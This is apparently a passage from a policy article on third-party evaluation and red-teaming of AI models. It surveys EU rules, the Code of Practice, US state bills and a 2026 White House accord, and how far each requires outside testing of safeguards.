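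Some public money is already available. A consortium led by FAR.AI won a European Commission contract to monitor chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from AI. SecureBio, one of its members, will spend three years providing and developing biological tests for the Commission. Public funding makes these evaluators less dependent on developers' money, but several still work with developers in other ways. If a funded auditor needs a company's permission to see a new model, the company keeps much of its influence over the auditor.

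### What the rules require

NPR reported in September 2026 that no law yet required third-party evaluation of AI models. There were many proposals, however, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans in the United States.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring attacks on safeguards. Under Article 55, the developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models, must conduct and document adversarial testing, but can use its own staff. The Act also lets the European Commission evaluate such a model, appoint independent experts and request access, so its evaluators need not rely on the developer's goodwill as METR and SecureBio do.

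The EU's Code of Practice goes further on outside evaluation, but only for companies that choose to sign it. Signatories commit to using qualified independent evaluators alongside their own, with two main exceptions. They don't need outside evaluators if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or if they searched early and can't find anyone suitable. The second exception could matter a good deal because the field has a few dozen organisations. Who counts as suitable is still unsettled, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about it.

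Under the Code, safeguards should withstand jailbreaks and malicious fine-tuning, and red-teaming is one of several accepted ways to evaluate a model. A signatory could still meet the commitment to outside evaluation by having outsiders test the model's capabilities, and leave most of the attacks on its safeguards to its own staff.

In the United States, Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. An annual audit can help check whether a company follows its safety procedures, but auditors don't have to attempt a jailbreak unless the rules call for one. Even a thorough attack once a year would miss most changes to a product that its developer updates every few weeks.

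Two California bills introduced in 2025 take different approaches. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits. Those bodies would largely have chosen the tests, so certification might not have involved attacks on a developer's safeguards. AB 1405 would set up a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. That could discourage the worst conflicts of interest, but it wouldn't oblige a developer to let anyone test its model.

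In the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, six companies pledged to work with an outside auditor or evaluator to assess their safety practices. A company could meet that pledge with a review of its procedures and no adversarial testing. OpenAI cites the accord as one reason for its November agreements, so the pledge may have had some effect, but OpenAI still chose its own assessors.
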